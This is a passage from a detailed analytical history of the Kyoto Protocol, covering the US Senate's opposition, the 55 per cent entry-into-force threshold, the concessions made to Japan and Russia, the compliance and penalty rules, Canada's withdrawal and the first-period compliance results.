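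The remaining explanation was that Clinton and Gore had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made them look climate-friendly. This explanation had the most support overall, although the Norwegians preferred the bluffing one. Interviewees pointed to Gore's order in Kyoto to be more flexible. One German said the Europeans inferred from it that they could get a deal on their own terms. An American said the administration had no strategy for the Senate, and that hundreds of people worked on the international side with no similar effort on domestic policy.

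Others found this cynical. They said both men cared about climate change and mentioned a White House task force that had held long discussions with industry after Kyoto. Hovi and colleagues also object that if the plan was to blame the Republicans, it would have made more sense to submit the treaty and let them vote it down.

The interviews took place about a decade after Kyoto, when the outcome was known, and included nobody from a developing country. At least one document from the time fits poorly with the idea that the White House had given up. A memo on negotiating guidance that Clinton's advisers sent him on 30 November 1997 (Sperling, McGinty and colleagues 1997, in *Kyoto*) listed developing-country commitments among four issues likely to need his decision, so the Senate's main demand was still under consideration on the eve of the conference. Clinton may have dropped it during the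 next eleven days. It is also quite possible that European delegates overestimated what he could deliver but he did not.

### Why presidents sign treaties that the Senate will not pass

Kyoto was part of a pattern. Bang and colleagues count eleven major environmental agreements between 1989 and 2011 that presidents signed but the United States did not ratify. Seven stalled in the Senate, and the other four never reached it.

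In some of these cases, the president may have miscounted the votes. If 64 senators favour a treaty, a president can reasonably hope to find three more, and votes are hard to predict because senators often put their state's industries ahead of their party. But nobody makes that mistake when the opposition is overwhelming, as it was over Kyoto.

Bang and colleagues look at what a president gains from signing a treaty, even if it is never ratified. Unlike a prime minister, who needs a majority in parliament to stay in office, a president serves a fixed term and can survive a defeat in Congress. Signing can please voters who care about the issue, build the president's legacy or encourage other governments.

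They cite the tougher target that the United States accepted at Kyoto as a sign that the delegation was no longer negotiating for the Senate. This evidence seems weak. Byrd, who knew the Senate as well as anyone, wrote to Clinton days after the conference that his "paramount" concern was the lack of developing-country commitments, and the original American offer would have failed on that point too. He reserved judgement on the target itself, passing on the administration's estimate that the counting rules reduced the 7 per cent cut to about 3 and complaining that he had not seen the calculation.

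### The exemption, the cost, the missing law and the parties

The most common explanation is the exemption for developing countries, which under the resolution was reason enough to reject the treaty. It is less clear that the United States would have ratified the treaty without the exemption. Hagel opened the 1997 debate by calling the need for a treaty "questionable". Bush later refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power stations, a purely domestic measure, mainly because of its cost.

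The cost of the American target worried senators. Byrd thought the country could not plausibly meet the target without a great deal of emissions trading. Wendell Ford, a Democrat from Kentucky, cited preliminary estimates of up to 600,000 lost jobs a year. Such figures came mostly from opponents, and the administration had none of its own to counter them.

Objections to the treaty's cost and to its exemption for developing countries partly overlapped, because senators expected factories to move to countries without caps. Hagel quoted a draft report for the Department of Energy which concluded that limits on six heavy industries would mainly shift output, jobs and emissions abroad. The same American cap would have looked cheaper to a senator from Kentucky if China and Mexico had been capped too.

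Bang and colleagues put more weight on the lack of domestic climate law. Before 1990, the United States often led environmental negotiations because its own laws were already stricter than most. Treaties therefore required foreign companies to meet standards that American companies already met, and Congress had little left to pass. With Kyoto, the president accepted an emissions target first and would then have had to ask Congress for the laws to meet it. Bush had promised during his campaign to propose a law on four power-station pollutants, including carbon dioxide, so his letter also ruled out one route to such a law. This explanation is limited, however, because senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farm states would have fought a domestic carbon law for many of the same reasons that they fought the treaty.

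Party politics cannot explain a 95 to 0 vote. Byrd and Ford were Democrats, and both the unions and the manufacturers' association opposed the treaty. Party mattered more afterwards. Republicans held 55 seats, so even a united Democratic party would have needed 22 Republican votes to ratify. *Climate Change/Military*, a White House memo from March 1998 (Steinberg, Stern and colleagues 1998), described hearings and paid advertisements in which Republicans claimed that Kyoto would weaken the armed forces, although the Pentagon was fairly satisfied with the exemption it had won for most multilateral operations. An American interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that relations between Congress and the administration were too bad for the two to coordinate any negotiating strategy.

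On this evidence, the exemption was enough to make the treaty unacceptable to the United States in 1997, but the lack of a domestic law and the regional interests behind that lack did more to prevent a later fix.

### Designs that might have won 67 votes

The design closest to the resolution would have set binding limits for the larger developing countries in 2008 to 2012, at levels that let their emissions grow. Byrd described something like this in January 1998, with limits suited to each country's circumstances and phased in gradually. He named China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Argentina as countries he hoped would commit.

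A target tied to economic growth might have suited developing countries. Argentina worked with American advisers on a target that linked its permitted emissions to its GDP, and the Clinton administration promoted such voluntary targets to China and others without immediate success. Argentina's willingness alone fell far short of what Byrd wanted, and China had refused outright at Kyoto. Even if China had agreed, Hagel and others might have voted no, and 34 senators are enough to block a treaty.

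The State Department had hoped to agree on caps for rich countries at Kyoto and reach a further agreement for the rest later. Byrd and Ford both rejected this plan in the 1997 debate. Negotiators could have written the later limits into the Kyoto treaty itself, with numbers and dates. Those limits would have been "specific scheduled commitments", but they would have started outside "the same compliance period", so they would have satisfied the Senate resolution only if enough senators shared Kerry's relaxed reading of that phrase.

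Victor's proposed price ceiling on allowances would have helped with the economic condition, since the resolution did not require a fixed limit on emissions, but the ceiling would have done little about the exemption.

The president could also have avoided the two-thirds vote by using an executive agreement. But the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements on Climate Change* points out that the government has traditionally handled major environmental agreements as treaties. Senators also guard their power to approve treaties. The safer kind of executive agreement, which both houses approve by ordinary legislation, would in practice have needed 60 senators instead of 67. Kyoto would have needed 60 anyway to pass the law carrying it out, so this route would have lowered the requirement by only seven votes.

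In 2012, Bang and colleagues saw only two ways to get a new climate treaty through the Senate. The treaty could require very little, like the 1992 Convention, which the United States ratified within months. Or Congress could pass a climate law first and the president could then negotiate a treaty based on it, which other large emitters would have to accept. They doubted that either would produce a demanding treaty that included the United States.

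A treaty designer in July 1997 could therefore read the vote as a firm refusal of any treaty that followed the Berlin Mandate. But the vote was a poor guide to what 67 senators would accept, because senators who wanted a stronger treaty and senators who wanted none had voted for the same text. Shortly before the roll call, Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Mandate. Byrd then said that the resolution was inconsistent with it, as he had intended.

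Senators' reactions to an actual draft would have been a better guide to whether the Senate would approve the treaty, and six senators, including Hagel and Kerry, were in the American delegation to the Kyoto talks. Without such a test, it was prudent to assume that the United States would stay out. Some negotiators seem to have allowed for this. A German and a Norwegian negotiator told Hovi and colleagues that the entry-into-force threshold, 55 per cent of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions, meant the treaty could take effect without American ratification.

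## Bringing the treaty into force without the United States

Under Article 25, the Protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day after at least 55 parties to the 1992 Convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of all Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Emissions from countries outside Annex I, such as China and India, did not count towards the 55 per cent, although some papers wrongly describe it as a share of world emissions.

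The first condition was easy to meet. Iceland became the 55th country to ratify on 23 May 2002, going by the dates in the UN's list, *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2003). But only three of those 55 countries (Iceland, Romania and the Czech Republic) counted towards the emissions condition, and together they accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the total.

### How negotiators arrived at 55 per cent

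*Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) describes how widely governments first disagreed about what should bring the treaty into force. The small island states wanted it to start after 30 ratifications from any countries, and Switzerland wanted 20. Norway proposed 50 ratifications plus 75 per cent of Annex I emissions. The United States preferred a threshold based on global emissions, but developing countries had not officially reported theirs. Iran and several other countries wanted every Annex I country to ratify first, which would have given each Annex I country a veto.

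At Kyoto, Japan and Canada wanted the treaty to take effect only after ratification by countries with 75 per cent of Annex I emissions. Developing countries wanted a threshold of no more than 50 per cent. Estrada, the conference chairman, insisted on a footnote warning ministers that 75 per cent would let one country block the treaty. Only the United States was big enough to do so, though the footnote did not name it. Estrada tried 60 per cent, then came down to 55 to make it harder for one or two countries to block the treaty. In the final session Canada asked for 65 and Japan for 60, and Estrada ruled that there was no consensus to change his figure. A threshold of 65 per cent would have let President Bush kill the treaty in 2001, because the other Annex I countries together had only 63.9 per cent of the emissions.

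Negotiators also settled the emissions data in advance so that nobody could dispute them. The official table covers only the 34 Annex I countries that had reported their emissions by the day governments adopted the Protocol. Ukraine had not reported by then, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the percentage.

### Which countries could block the treaty

The table, which the UN printed with the text of the Protocol, puts Annex I emissions in 1990 at 13,728 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The countries that ratified therefore needed a combined total of about 7,551 million. The United States had emitted 4,957 million tonnes and Australia 289 million. The amount that could still be missing was:

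without the United States: 13,728 − 4,957 − 7,551 = 1,220

without Australia as well: 1,220 − 289 = 931

Once the United States refused to ratify, any country with emissions above 1,220 million tonnes could block the treaty alone. Only Russia, with 2,389 million, was that large. Japan fell short by 47 million tonnes. When Australia also stayed out, that threshold fell to 931 million, so Japan and Germany could each block it too.

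| Country that also stays out | Its share of the 1990 total | Share left without it and the United States | Share left without Australia as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.9% | 61.8% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Germany | 7.4% | 56.5% | 54.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3% | 59.6% | 57.5% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 60.6% | 58.5% |

Germany was never likely to use its veto, because EU environment ministers had promised to pursue ratification with or without the Americans. That left Russia and Japan. *International Political History of the Kyoto Protocol* (Dessai, Lacasta and Vincent, 2003) also lists Canada and Australia among the countries whose ratification was essential. The treaty could not have entered into force if all four had refused, but it could have if only Canada and Australia had. Those two countries' influence came mostly from bargaining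 alongside Japan and Russia, and from the practice of deciding by consensus.

### The failed talks at The Hague

Governments first tried to finish the Protocol's rules in The Hague in November 2000, while the United States was still taking part and before any industrialised country had ratified. On the last morning, after negotiating all night, ministers still disagreed about forest credits, limits on buying allowances abroad and money for developing countries (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2000).

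The American position on forests would have greatly weakened the caps. The United States calculated that good management of its existing forests saved 300 million tonnes of carbon a year, equal to 1,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 22 per cent of the country's 1990 emissions. The EU wanted only limited forest credits and a 50 per cent limit on the use of the trading mechanisms so that countries would cut emissions at home.

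Early that morning the two sides seemed to have a compromise on forests, but European negotiators then rejected it as too harmful to the environment and too favourable to the Americans, according to a press report in the archive of the Global Policy Forum. Dessai and colleagues doubt that a deal on forests would have been enough. For most of the conference, industrialised countries had neglected developing countries' requests, and they offered new money only a day before the end. The conference president, Dutch environment minister Jan Pronk, also presented his compromise text only then.

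Ministers suspended the conference and agreed to resume it the following summer. In the meantime Bush rejected the treaty. A deal in The Hague would probably not have changed that, since the Senate's main objection was the exemption for developing countries.

### What Japan, Russia and Canada obtained in 2001

European officials spent the spring of 2001 gathering support in Moscow, Tehran, Beijing and Tokyo. When the talks resumed in Bonn on 16 July, delegates expected another failure to end the Protocol. Most accepted the deal Pronk proposed that Thursday, but Japan, Russia, Canada and Australia held out. Ministers reached agreement early the next Monday, after 48 hours of continuous negotiation.

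The most valuable concession let countries claim credit for managing existing forests, up to a limit set for each country. A Government of Canada paper gives the annual limits as 17.6 million tonnes for Russia, 13 million for Japan and 12 million for Canada. It labels these as carbon dioxide, but they are tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 3.67 times as much carbon dioxide. Japan's limit came to about 4 per cent of its base-year emissions, according to the campaign group Rising Tide's *Summary of the Climate Change Agreement COP6.5 (BONN), 16th-23rd July 2001* (2001). Japan had to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below that base, so existing forests could cover about two-thirds of the cut.

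The day after the agreement, Russia held up the talks because it wanted twice as many forest credits as the deal gave it. It got nearly that many at the next conference, in Marrakesh that autumn. Dessai and colleagues found this hard to understand, because Russia was a seller and extra credits would push down the price. The extra credits came to about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, small beside a surplus that later averaged more than a billion. The concession therefore mattered less for adding to the surplus than for showing that a country could reopen a finished deal and gain from it.

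The Marrakesh Accords also relaxed the reporting rules so that a country that reported badly on its forests could still take part in emissions trading. Russia apparently could not meet the reporting standard, so a stricter rule would have prevented it from selling its surplus allowances.

The EU gave up its numerical limit on buying allowances abroad, and Japan got governments to postpone deciding whether penalties would be legally binding. Developing countries obtained three new funds, mainly to help them adapt to climate change. The EU, Canada and four other countries promised 450 million euros a year by 2005 for these funds and related programmes. Dessai and colleagues believe developing countries accepted the rest of the package in return for this money.

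### Russia waits for a better offer

Most governments found the Marrakesh rules acceptable. The EU's members ratified the treaty in May 2002, Japan in June, and Poland and Canada in December. By November 2003, 120 parties had ratified, but they accounted for only 44.2 per cent of Annex I emissions. The treaty could not enter into force without Russia, even if every other willing country joined.

Ratification seemed unlikely to require emission cuts from Russia, whose emissions were far below its cap. But it looked less profitable than it had in 1997, because the United States, the largest expected buyer of Russian allowances, had withdrawn. In April 2004 the Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued in a commentary that President Vladimir Putin's decision was purely about foreign policy, and that the United States had little to offer him, while the EU could support Russia's bid to join the World Trade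 Organization (WTO). The commentary proposed that Russia promise higher gas prices and ratify Kyoto in return for that support.

At a summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004, the EU signed an agreement backing Russia's WTO entry and dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol. He denied that the two issues were linked, but the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid* quotes him as saying that the EU's flexibility "cannot but affect positively our position on the Kyoto Protocol".

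This is good evidence that the EU and Russia informally exchanged a trade deal for ratification, but not that they had a formal agreement to do so. The EU had its own commercial reasons to finish six years of trade talks, and Putin set no date for ratification. His cabinet sent the treaty to parliament four months later, on 30 September. UNFCCC's *Russian decision on ratification* (2004) confirmed that, without the United States, only Russia could bring the total above 55 per cent.

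The Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, voted in favour on 22 October, and Putin signed the law on 4 November. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November, raising the total to nearly 62 per cent. On 16 February 2005 the Protocol became binding on 128 parties, 30 of them industrialised countries with caps, as Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004) reported.

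When the treaty took effect in 2005, more than seven years had passed since the Kyoto conference, and the first commitment period was less than three years away. Article 3 required countries with caps to show "demonstrable progress" by 2005, and required talks on the next round of caps to begin by the end of that year.

### Would another threshold have worked better?

The same emissions table shows which countries could have blocked the treaty under other thresholds, once the United States and Australia had stayed out.

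| Share of Annex I emissions required | Countries that could block the treaty alone |
|---|---|
| 40% | None |
| 50% | Russia |
| 55% | Russia, Japan, Germany |
| 60% | Those three, plus the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Poland, France and Spain |
| 65% or 75% | The United States had already blocked it |

Caps raise costs for a country's industries, so its government has good reason to want a high threshold, which ensures that it will not be bound until most of its competitors are. That may be why Japan and Canada asked for 75 per cent. A high threshold can also make governments more willing to ratify early, since their ratification has no effect until enough others follow. But each rise in the threshold lets more countries demand concessions in return for joining.

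If the threshold had counted only countries, as the small island states proposed, the treaty would have entered into force in December 2000 without limiting anyone's emissions. Thirty countries had ratified by the end of September, enough to meet the proposed threshold, but none of them had an emission cap.

A threshold of around 40 per cent looks better in hindsight. Poland's ratification in December 2002 would have met it, and the treaty would have entered into force in March 2003, almost two years earlier and without any need to offer Russia anything in return for ratifying. But some governments might have hesitated to ratify if doing so had bound them but not Russia. A treaty whose capped members had produced only two-fifths of the industrialised world's emissions would also have been harder to present as a global response. Lowering the threshold only to 50 per cent would have removed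 Japan's veto but not Russia's.

### Rescue or dilution

Critics of the Bonn and Marrakesh deals called the result "Kyoto-lite". Dessai and colleagues cite a 2002 modelling study by Michel den Elzen and André de Moor, which estimated that the treaty as it stood before The Hague would have cut emissions by 755 million tonnes of carbon. The figure fell to 130 million after Bonn. The American withdrawal accounted for 520 million tonnes of the loss, and the concessions accounted for most of the remaining 105 million.

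These numbers support both sides. More than four-fifths of the loss came from the American exit, which the concessions to Japan and Russia did not cause. But the treaty would still have cut 235 million tonnes without the United States, and the changes at Bonn removed about 45 per cent of that. The critics also worried that, because the countries that held out longest got the most, developing countries would expect equally generous terms when their turn came to accept caps.

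Dessai and colleagues accept much of this but still think the deal was worthwhile. The Marrakesh conference completed the rules, so governments knew what they were ratifying, and it set up a working system for counting and trading emissions. Dessai and colleagues hoped that governments would treat the first period as a trial and tighten the system later. Japan had a near-veto in July 2001, and the alternative to a deal with it was probably no binding treaty, so "rescue" seems the fairer word for that deal. Japan ratified the treaty within a year.

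This account fits Russia, Canada and Australia less well. Russia took its extra forest credits in 2001 and then waited three years for help joining the WTO. Canada, which could not have blocked the treaty alone, ratified but later withdrew. Australia helped loosen the rules and then stayed out until 12 December 2007, when it ratified after a change of government. Its cap became binding on 11 March 2008, ten weeks after the first commitment period began.

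## Enforcing the caps: the penalty rules and Canada's withdrawal

Enforcing the caps meant establishing what each country had emitted, comparing it with the country's assigned amount and deciding what to do about any excess. Governments wrote most of the rules for this in Marrakesh in 2001 and formally adopted them in Montreal in 2005, at the first meeting of the Protocol's parties. Checks on national figures were unusually strict for an environmental treaty, but the penalties were much weaker. Canada, the only country to leave the Protocol, never faced a penalty for exceeding its cap.

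### From a national inventory to a ruling

Article 5 required each capped country to have a national system for estimating its emissions at least a year before the first period began. Every April each one sent the climate secretariat an inventory of its emissions up to the year before last, so the figures for 2012 were due in April 2014.

A team of experts then reviewed the inventory. Governments nominated the experts, who served as individuals. Wold and colleagues say these teams may be the Protocol's most innovative feature, because most governments believe outside checks on their reports infringe their sovereignty.

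A review could change a country's cap. Canada first reported 1990 emissions of 598.9 million tonnes. After a team visited Ottawa in November 2007, Canada lowered the figure to 594.0 million, according to the UNFCCC review. This change reduced its five-year assigned amount by about 23 million tonnes. Environment Canada's *Climate Change Plan for the Purposes of the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act* (2009) explains that the assigned amount then stayed fixed at 2,792 million tonnes, even though Canada later lowered its 1990 estimate again.

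If a team found a problem that the country did not fix, the case went to the Compliance Committee. A country could also refer itself or another country, but the secretariat could not refer anyone. The committee had two branches of ten members each:

- The facilitative branch gave advice and could warn a country that seemed likely to exceed its cap.
- The enforcement branch, whose members needed legal experience, ruled on whether a country had followed the reporting rules, qualified to use the trading mechanisms and kept within its cap.

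An enforcement ruling needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from Annex I countries and a majority of the others. As a result, neither rich nor poor countries could rule against a government on their own.

A contested ruling on a country's cap for the first period was unlikely before mid-2016, more than three years after the period ended. Countries had until November 2015, 100 days after the experts finished reviewing the 2012 figures, to buy allowances or credits to cover any shortfall. Under the timetable in the UNFCCC rules, written submissions, a hearing, a preliminary finding and a reply could then take another seven or eight months. A country could appeal to the meeting of all the parties, but only on the ground that the enforcement branch had denied it due process.

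### The penalty for exceeding a cap

If a country was still over its cap after the 100 days, the enforcement branch had to declare it in breach and apply three consequences:

- It deducted 1.3 times the excess from the country's assigned amount for the second period.
- It required a plan, normally within three months, showing how the country would meet its next cap, followed by yearly progress reports.
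- It suspended the country's right to sell allowances until the country could show that it would meet that next cap.

Governments had considered harsher options, according to a 2002 article by Xueman Wang and Glenn Wiser that Wold and colleagues excerpt. Many governments feared that fines would make the treaty harder to ratify at home. Another proposal would have let a country pay into a fund for emission-cutting projects, but some governments saw this as a fine and others as a disguised price ceiling. Governments settled on the deduction because nothing stronger was politically possible. The rate of 1.3 was a compromise between those that wanted a one-to-one deduction and those that wanted a higher rate.

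An extra 30 per cent over five years works like interest of about 5.4 per cent a year. Many environmentalists called the deduction "borrowing", the one form of flexibility the United States had failed to get at Kyoto.

The other two consequences were weak. The branch could "review and assess" a country's plan but not reject it, because some negotiators feared that the branch would otherwise dictate national policy. The suspension stopped a country from selling allowances but not from buying them, and a country over its cap rarely has any to sell.

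Suspension was a more serious threat to countries that broke the reporting rules, because they could lose access to all three trading mechanisms. *The Desirability of Depoliticization* (Huggins, 2015) lists eight countries whose cases the enforcement branch had decided: Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. These cases concerned how countries measured emissions or kept their accounts, not whether they had exceeded a cap. Canada's case concerned its national registry, which was missing from its first report, and the branch dropped the case in 2008 once the registry was running.

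Lithuania lost its trading rights because of flaws in its system for estimating emissions. It made changes and asked for its rights back, but the branch refused because the expert reviewers found the changes insufficient. Lithuania regained them after making more changes. Like several of the other countries on the list, it had surplus allowances to sell, so exclusion from the market could cost it money.

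The facilitative branch achieved less. In 2006 South Africa, on behalf of developing countries, complained that 15 capped countries had not reported on their "demonstrable progress". The branch dropped the cases against Latvia and Slovenia but could not reach a three-quarters majority for or against proceeding with the other 13. Huggins found that the expert review teams did much of the advisory work meant for this branch.

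### Why Article 18 left the penalties in doubt

Article 18 of the Protocol required governments to agree on a compliance procedure at their first meeting, and required a treaty amendment for any procedure with "binding consequences". Japan had insisted in 2001 on postponing the decision on whether the penalties would be binding, so governments still had to make it in Montreal.

An amendment would have bound only the parties that accepted it, so a country that expected to miss its cap could have declined. An ordinary decision would apply to everyone at once but, on a plain reading of Article 18, could not make the consequences legally binding. Governments chose the ordinary decision and agreed to consider a Saudi proposal for an amendment by the end of 2007, but they never adopted one.

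The missing amendment probably mattered less than it might seem, because officials could suspend a country's trading rights without its cooperation through the secretariat's central log, which checked every transfer. The Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, pointed out that the Umbrella Group, an alliance of mostly non-European industrialised countries, had fought hard in Marrakesh for a procedure to restore suspended rights. The network took this as a sign that these governments expected the penalties to bind them.

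Officials could deduct tonnes only from a country that had a second cap, and Article 21 required the country's written consent to any new cap. An amendment on compliance would not have fixed this flaw.

### Canada's cap and its emissions

Canada ratified the Protocol in December 2002, under the Liberal prime minister Jean Chrétien. Its cap of 6 per cent below 1990 levels allowed it to emit an average of 558 million tonnes a year, but its emissions in 2002 were already about 715 million. Canada is a large producer of oil and gas, and its provinces control much of its energy policy. After the United States, its main trading partner, withdrew, Canada was the only country in the Americas with a cap.

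Delay made Canada's target harder to reach. In 1997 the country could have expected to meet it by cutting about 6 million tonnes a year. When the Liberals finished their plan in 2005, it needed to cut about 45 million tonnes a year.

The Conservatives under Stephen Harper took office in early 2006 and said they would not implement the treaty. But they lacked a majority in the House of Commons, and in June 2007 the opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act. The Act required the government to publish a plan each year for meeting the cap and to make the necessary regulations.

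The government had argued that compliance would cause a deep recession. According to Environment Canada, strictly meeting the target would reduce 2008 GDP by more than 6.5 per cent compared with projections, and leave the economy about 51 billion Canadian dollars smaller than in 2007. For comparison, GDP fell 4.9 per cent in the recession of 1981–82.

The government published the annual plans, but they were not designed to meet the cap. The environmental group Friends of the Earth took the government to court. In October 2008 the Federal Court ruled that the Act made the government answerable to parliament and the public for its climate policy, not to judges. The appeal court agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Unlike the United States, Canada had a domestic law to carry out the treaty, but its courts would not enforce it.

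Canada's emissions fell from about 735 million tonnes in 2008 to 690 million in 2009, mainly because of the recession. By 2011 they had risen to 702 million, according to a UNFCCC review, about 26 per cent above the annual average the cap allowed. Canada had made almost no use of the trading mechanisms. UNFCCC accounts show that its registry held only 331,031 project credits beyond its original allowances at the end of 2011, when it was on course to need roughly 700 million.

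### The announcement and the notice rule

On 12 December 2011, after returning from the climate conference in Durban, environment minister Peter Kent announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol. *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, reproduces his statement. Kent objected that the treaty did not cover the United States or China, and accused the Liberals of signing it with no intention of meeting the target. He said that complying in 2012 would require the equivalent of taking every vehicle off Canada's roads. Otherwise, he said, the country would lose thousands of jobs or send 14 billion dollars to other countries, about 1,600 dollars per family.

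The 14 billion dollars was an estimate of what Canada would have to pay for enough foreign allowances and credits to comply. Many reports described it as a penalty, but the treaty contained no fines. The Green Party of Canada argued at the time that nothing in the Protocol could force the country to spend anything.

The Taipei Times (2011) put the cost of covering Canada's emissions shortfall at 6.7 billion US dollars, while the Canadian economist Andrew Leach put it at perhaps 19 billion dollars. The price of credits then collapsed, and by the end of 2012 project credits cost less than one euro each. At that price Canada could have covered its whole shortfall for under a billion euros, although such a large purchase would probably have pushed the price up.

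Article 27 allowed a country to give notice of withdrawal once it had been a party for three years, which for Canada meant from February 2008. Withdrawal took effect one year after the UN received the notice. Canada's notice arrived on 15 December 2011, according to the United Nations notification, so Canada left on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended.

Canada left before its five-year emissions total was complete. If it had waited until January 2012 to give notice, it would still have been a party when the period ended at the end of 2012, and it might have had to answer for its excess emissions even after leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty has no further duties under it, but withdrawal does not cancel obligations already created by carrying out the treaty.

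Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of Parliament, asked the Federal Court to declare the withdrawal unlawful on the grounds that it violated the Implementation Act. Parliament repealed the Act in June 2012, and the following month the court ruled that the government could leave a treaty without Parliament's approval.

In February 2012, while Canada was still a party, the facilitative branch warned it in writing that it was likely to miss its cap. Canada's chief negotiator replied that there was "little value in further engagement", since Canada would have left before anyone assessed its compliance. The secretariat's note *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2014) reproduces this reply. The secretariat was unsure whether Canada owed the remaining reports under the Protocol, and doubted that the committee could enforce anything beyond a declaration of non-compliance.

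Christiana Figueres, the UN's climate chief, said that Canada still had a legal obligation under the 1992 Convention to reduce its emissions, according to UN News' *Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto Protocol regrettable*. But the Convention did not cap Canada's emissions.

### What the penalty would have meant for Canada

A rough calculation shows how the deduction would have worked. If Canada had emitted as much in each of the five years as it did in 2011, the figures in millions of tonnes would be:

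five-year emissions: 5 × 701.8 = 3,509

excess: 3,509 − 2,792 = 717

deduction: 717 × 1.3 = 932

That deduction's effect would have depended almost entirely on what Canada did next. The second period lasted eight years, so a cap at the same 94 per cent would have given Canada 4,467 million tonnes before the deduction.

| Canada's choice | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Stay and accept a second cap of 94 per cent | Average allowance falls from 558 to 442 million tonnes a year, 37 per cent below 2011 emissions |
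| Stay and negotiate a second cap of about 114 per cent | The higher cap cancels out the deduction |
| Stay without a second cap | No assigned amount to deduct from |
| Leave before the end of 2012 | Probably no ruling at all |

If Canada had stayed in the Protocol without accepting a second cap, the enforcement branch could still have declared it in breach. But the required plan would have had no future cap to meet, and Canada would have had no new allowances to sell. Offsetting Behaviour's *Post Kyoto* (2011), a blog post summarising Leach's analysis, also concludes that the only relevant penalty was a harsher target in a period that Canada was planning not to join.

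Withdrawing therefore saved Canada 14 billion dollars compared with complying. But Canada could also have stayed in the protocol and refused to pay, and compared with that, withdrawing mainly spared the government a public ruling against it.

### Barrett's objection and the example of Japan

Scott Barrett, the economist who proposed a treaty system based on technical standards, had criticised the penalty rule long before Canada left. He argued that a penalty does not bind a state that can postpone it, negotiate it away or leave the treaty, so in effect the rule depended on the offending country accepting its own penalty.

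Wang and Wiser report that negotiators had similar worries. A country could carry its shortfall from one period to the next until the others accepted that it would never make it up. Australia's foreign ministry warned that governments would allow for any expected deduction when they negotiated their next cap. Raising the penalty rate would not have solved either problem, and it would have given a country far over its cap another reason to leave.

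Raúl Estrada, who had chaired the Kyoto negotiations, blamed the limits of international law. He told Le Roux (2012), in *Kyoto under the microscope in quest for new climate deal*, that nobody can ask the Security Council to send an expedition against a country that misses its target.

Defenders of the system can reply that other countries complied even though they could have avoided the penalties in the same ways. Japan's emissions in the first period averaged about 1.4 per cent above its base-year level, while its cap was 6 per cent below. Forest credits covered about half of that gap, and the government and power companies bought more than enough credits abroad to cover the rest. Japan had already refused a second cap in 2010, so the deduction was no more of a threat to Japan than to Canada.

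Something other than the penalty must therefore have persuaded Japan to pay. Published inventories and expert reviews made any breach easy to see, and a Japanese government had obvious reasons not to break a treaty named after Kyoto. Canada went through the same reviews and faced much bad publicity, but it was about 26 per cent over its cap, compared with about 8 per cent for Japan before forests and credits, and its government had opposed the treaty since taking office. Review and publicity did not keep Canada in the treaty, though they may be enough for a government that wants to comply and can afford the shortfall.

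## Judging the result: did the caps reduce emissions?

Every country that remained bound by its cap through the first period complied with it. Researchers disagree about whether the caps lowered those countries' emissions, and world emissions kept rising throughout.

### Full compliance and a large surplus

Shishlov and colleagues found from the final accounts that all 36 full participants complied, including nine that needed the trading mechanisms to do so. The nine were Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland, according to the publisher's press release, *Final Kyoto analysis shows 100% compliance* (2016). Their combined emissions above their caps were only about 1 per cent of the emissions the caps covered.

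Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their caps allowed. This gap does not measure how much the treaty cut emissions. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to hot air from the formerly communist countries.

The group would have complied even without hot air, as the press release stresses, but by only 0.2 billion tonnes a year. The forest accounting rules contributed another 0.4 billion, so without either the group would have been about 0.2 billion tonnes a year over its limit. Clean Development Mechanism credits for 0.3 billion tonnes a year could just have covered that excess.

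The count of 36 also leaves out the United States and Canada. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including them would have reduced the surplus by 1 billion tonnes a year, to 1.4 billion. The caps agreed at Kyoto were so loose in total that the whole group could have met them even with the United States and Canada emitting as much as they did.

Compliance looks weaker under a stricter test. *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes* (de Silva and Tenreyro, 2021) ignores trading, compares each country's 2012 emissions with its target, and finds compliance "mixed". All the countries whose targets let them emit more than in 2005 met those targets, except Croatia. Only a few countries met targets that required cuts from 2005 levels. The treaty allowed trading and counted five years together, so this is a poor test of legal compliance, but it is a better guide to which countries had to change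 anything.

Compliance cost the EU at most 0.1 per cent of GDP and Japan even less, between a tenth and a quarter of what experts had predicted. Grubb adds that emissions in both were at least 20 per cent below the main projections made after Kyoto, and sees this as evidence that legal commitments matter. But nobody making projections in the late 1990s could have allowed for the financial crisis of 2008, and costs would also have been low if the caps demanded little.

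### Estimating emissions without the treaty

To measure how the caps affected emissions, researchers need to estimate what capped countries would have emitted without them. Most use one of two methods.

Difference-in-differences compares changes in two groups. Suppose that over a decade a capped country's emissions fall from 100 to 98 while an uncapped country's rise from 100 to 112. The estimated effect of the cap is a reduction of 14 points. The estimate is valid only if both countries' emissions would have followed the same trend without the cap. If the uncapped country's emissions were already growing by 12 per cent a decade and the capped country's were flat, 12 of the 14 points would have appeared without any treaty.

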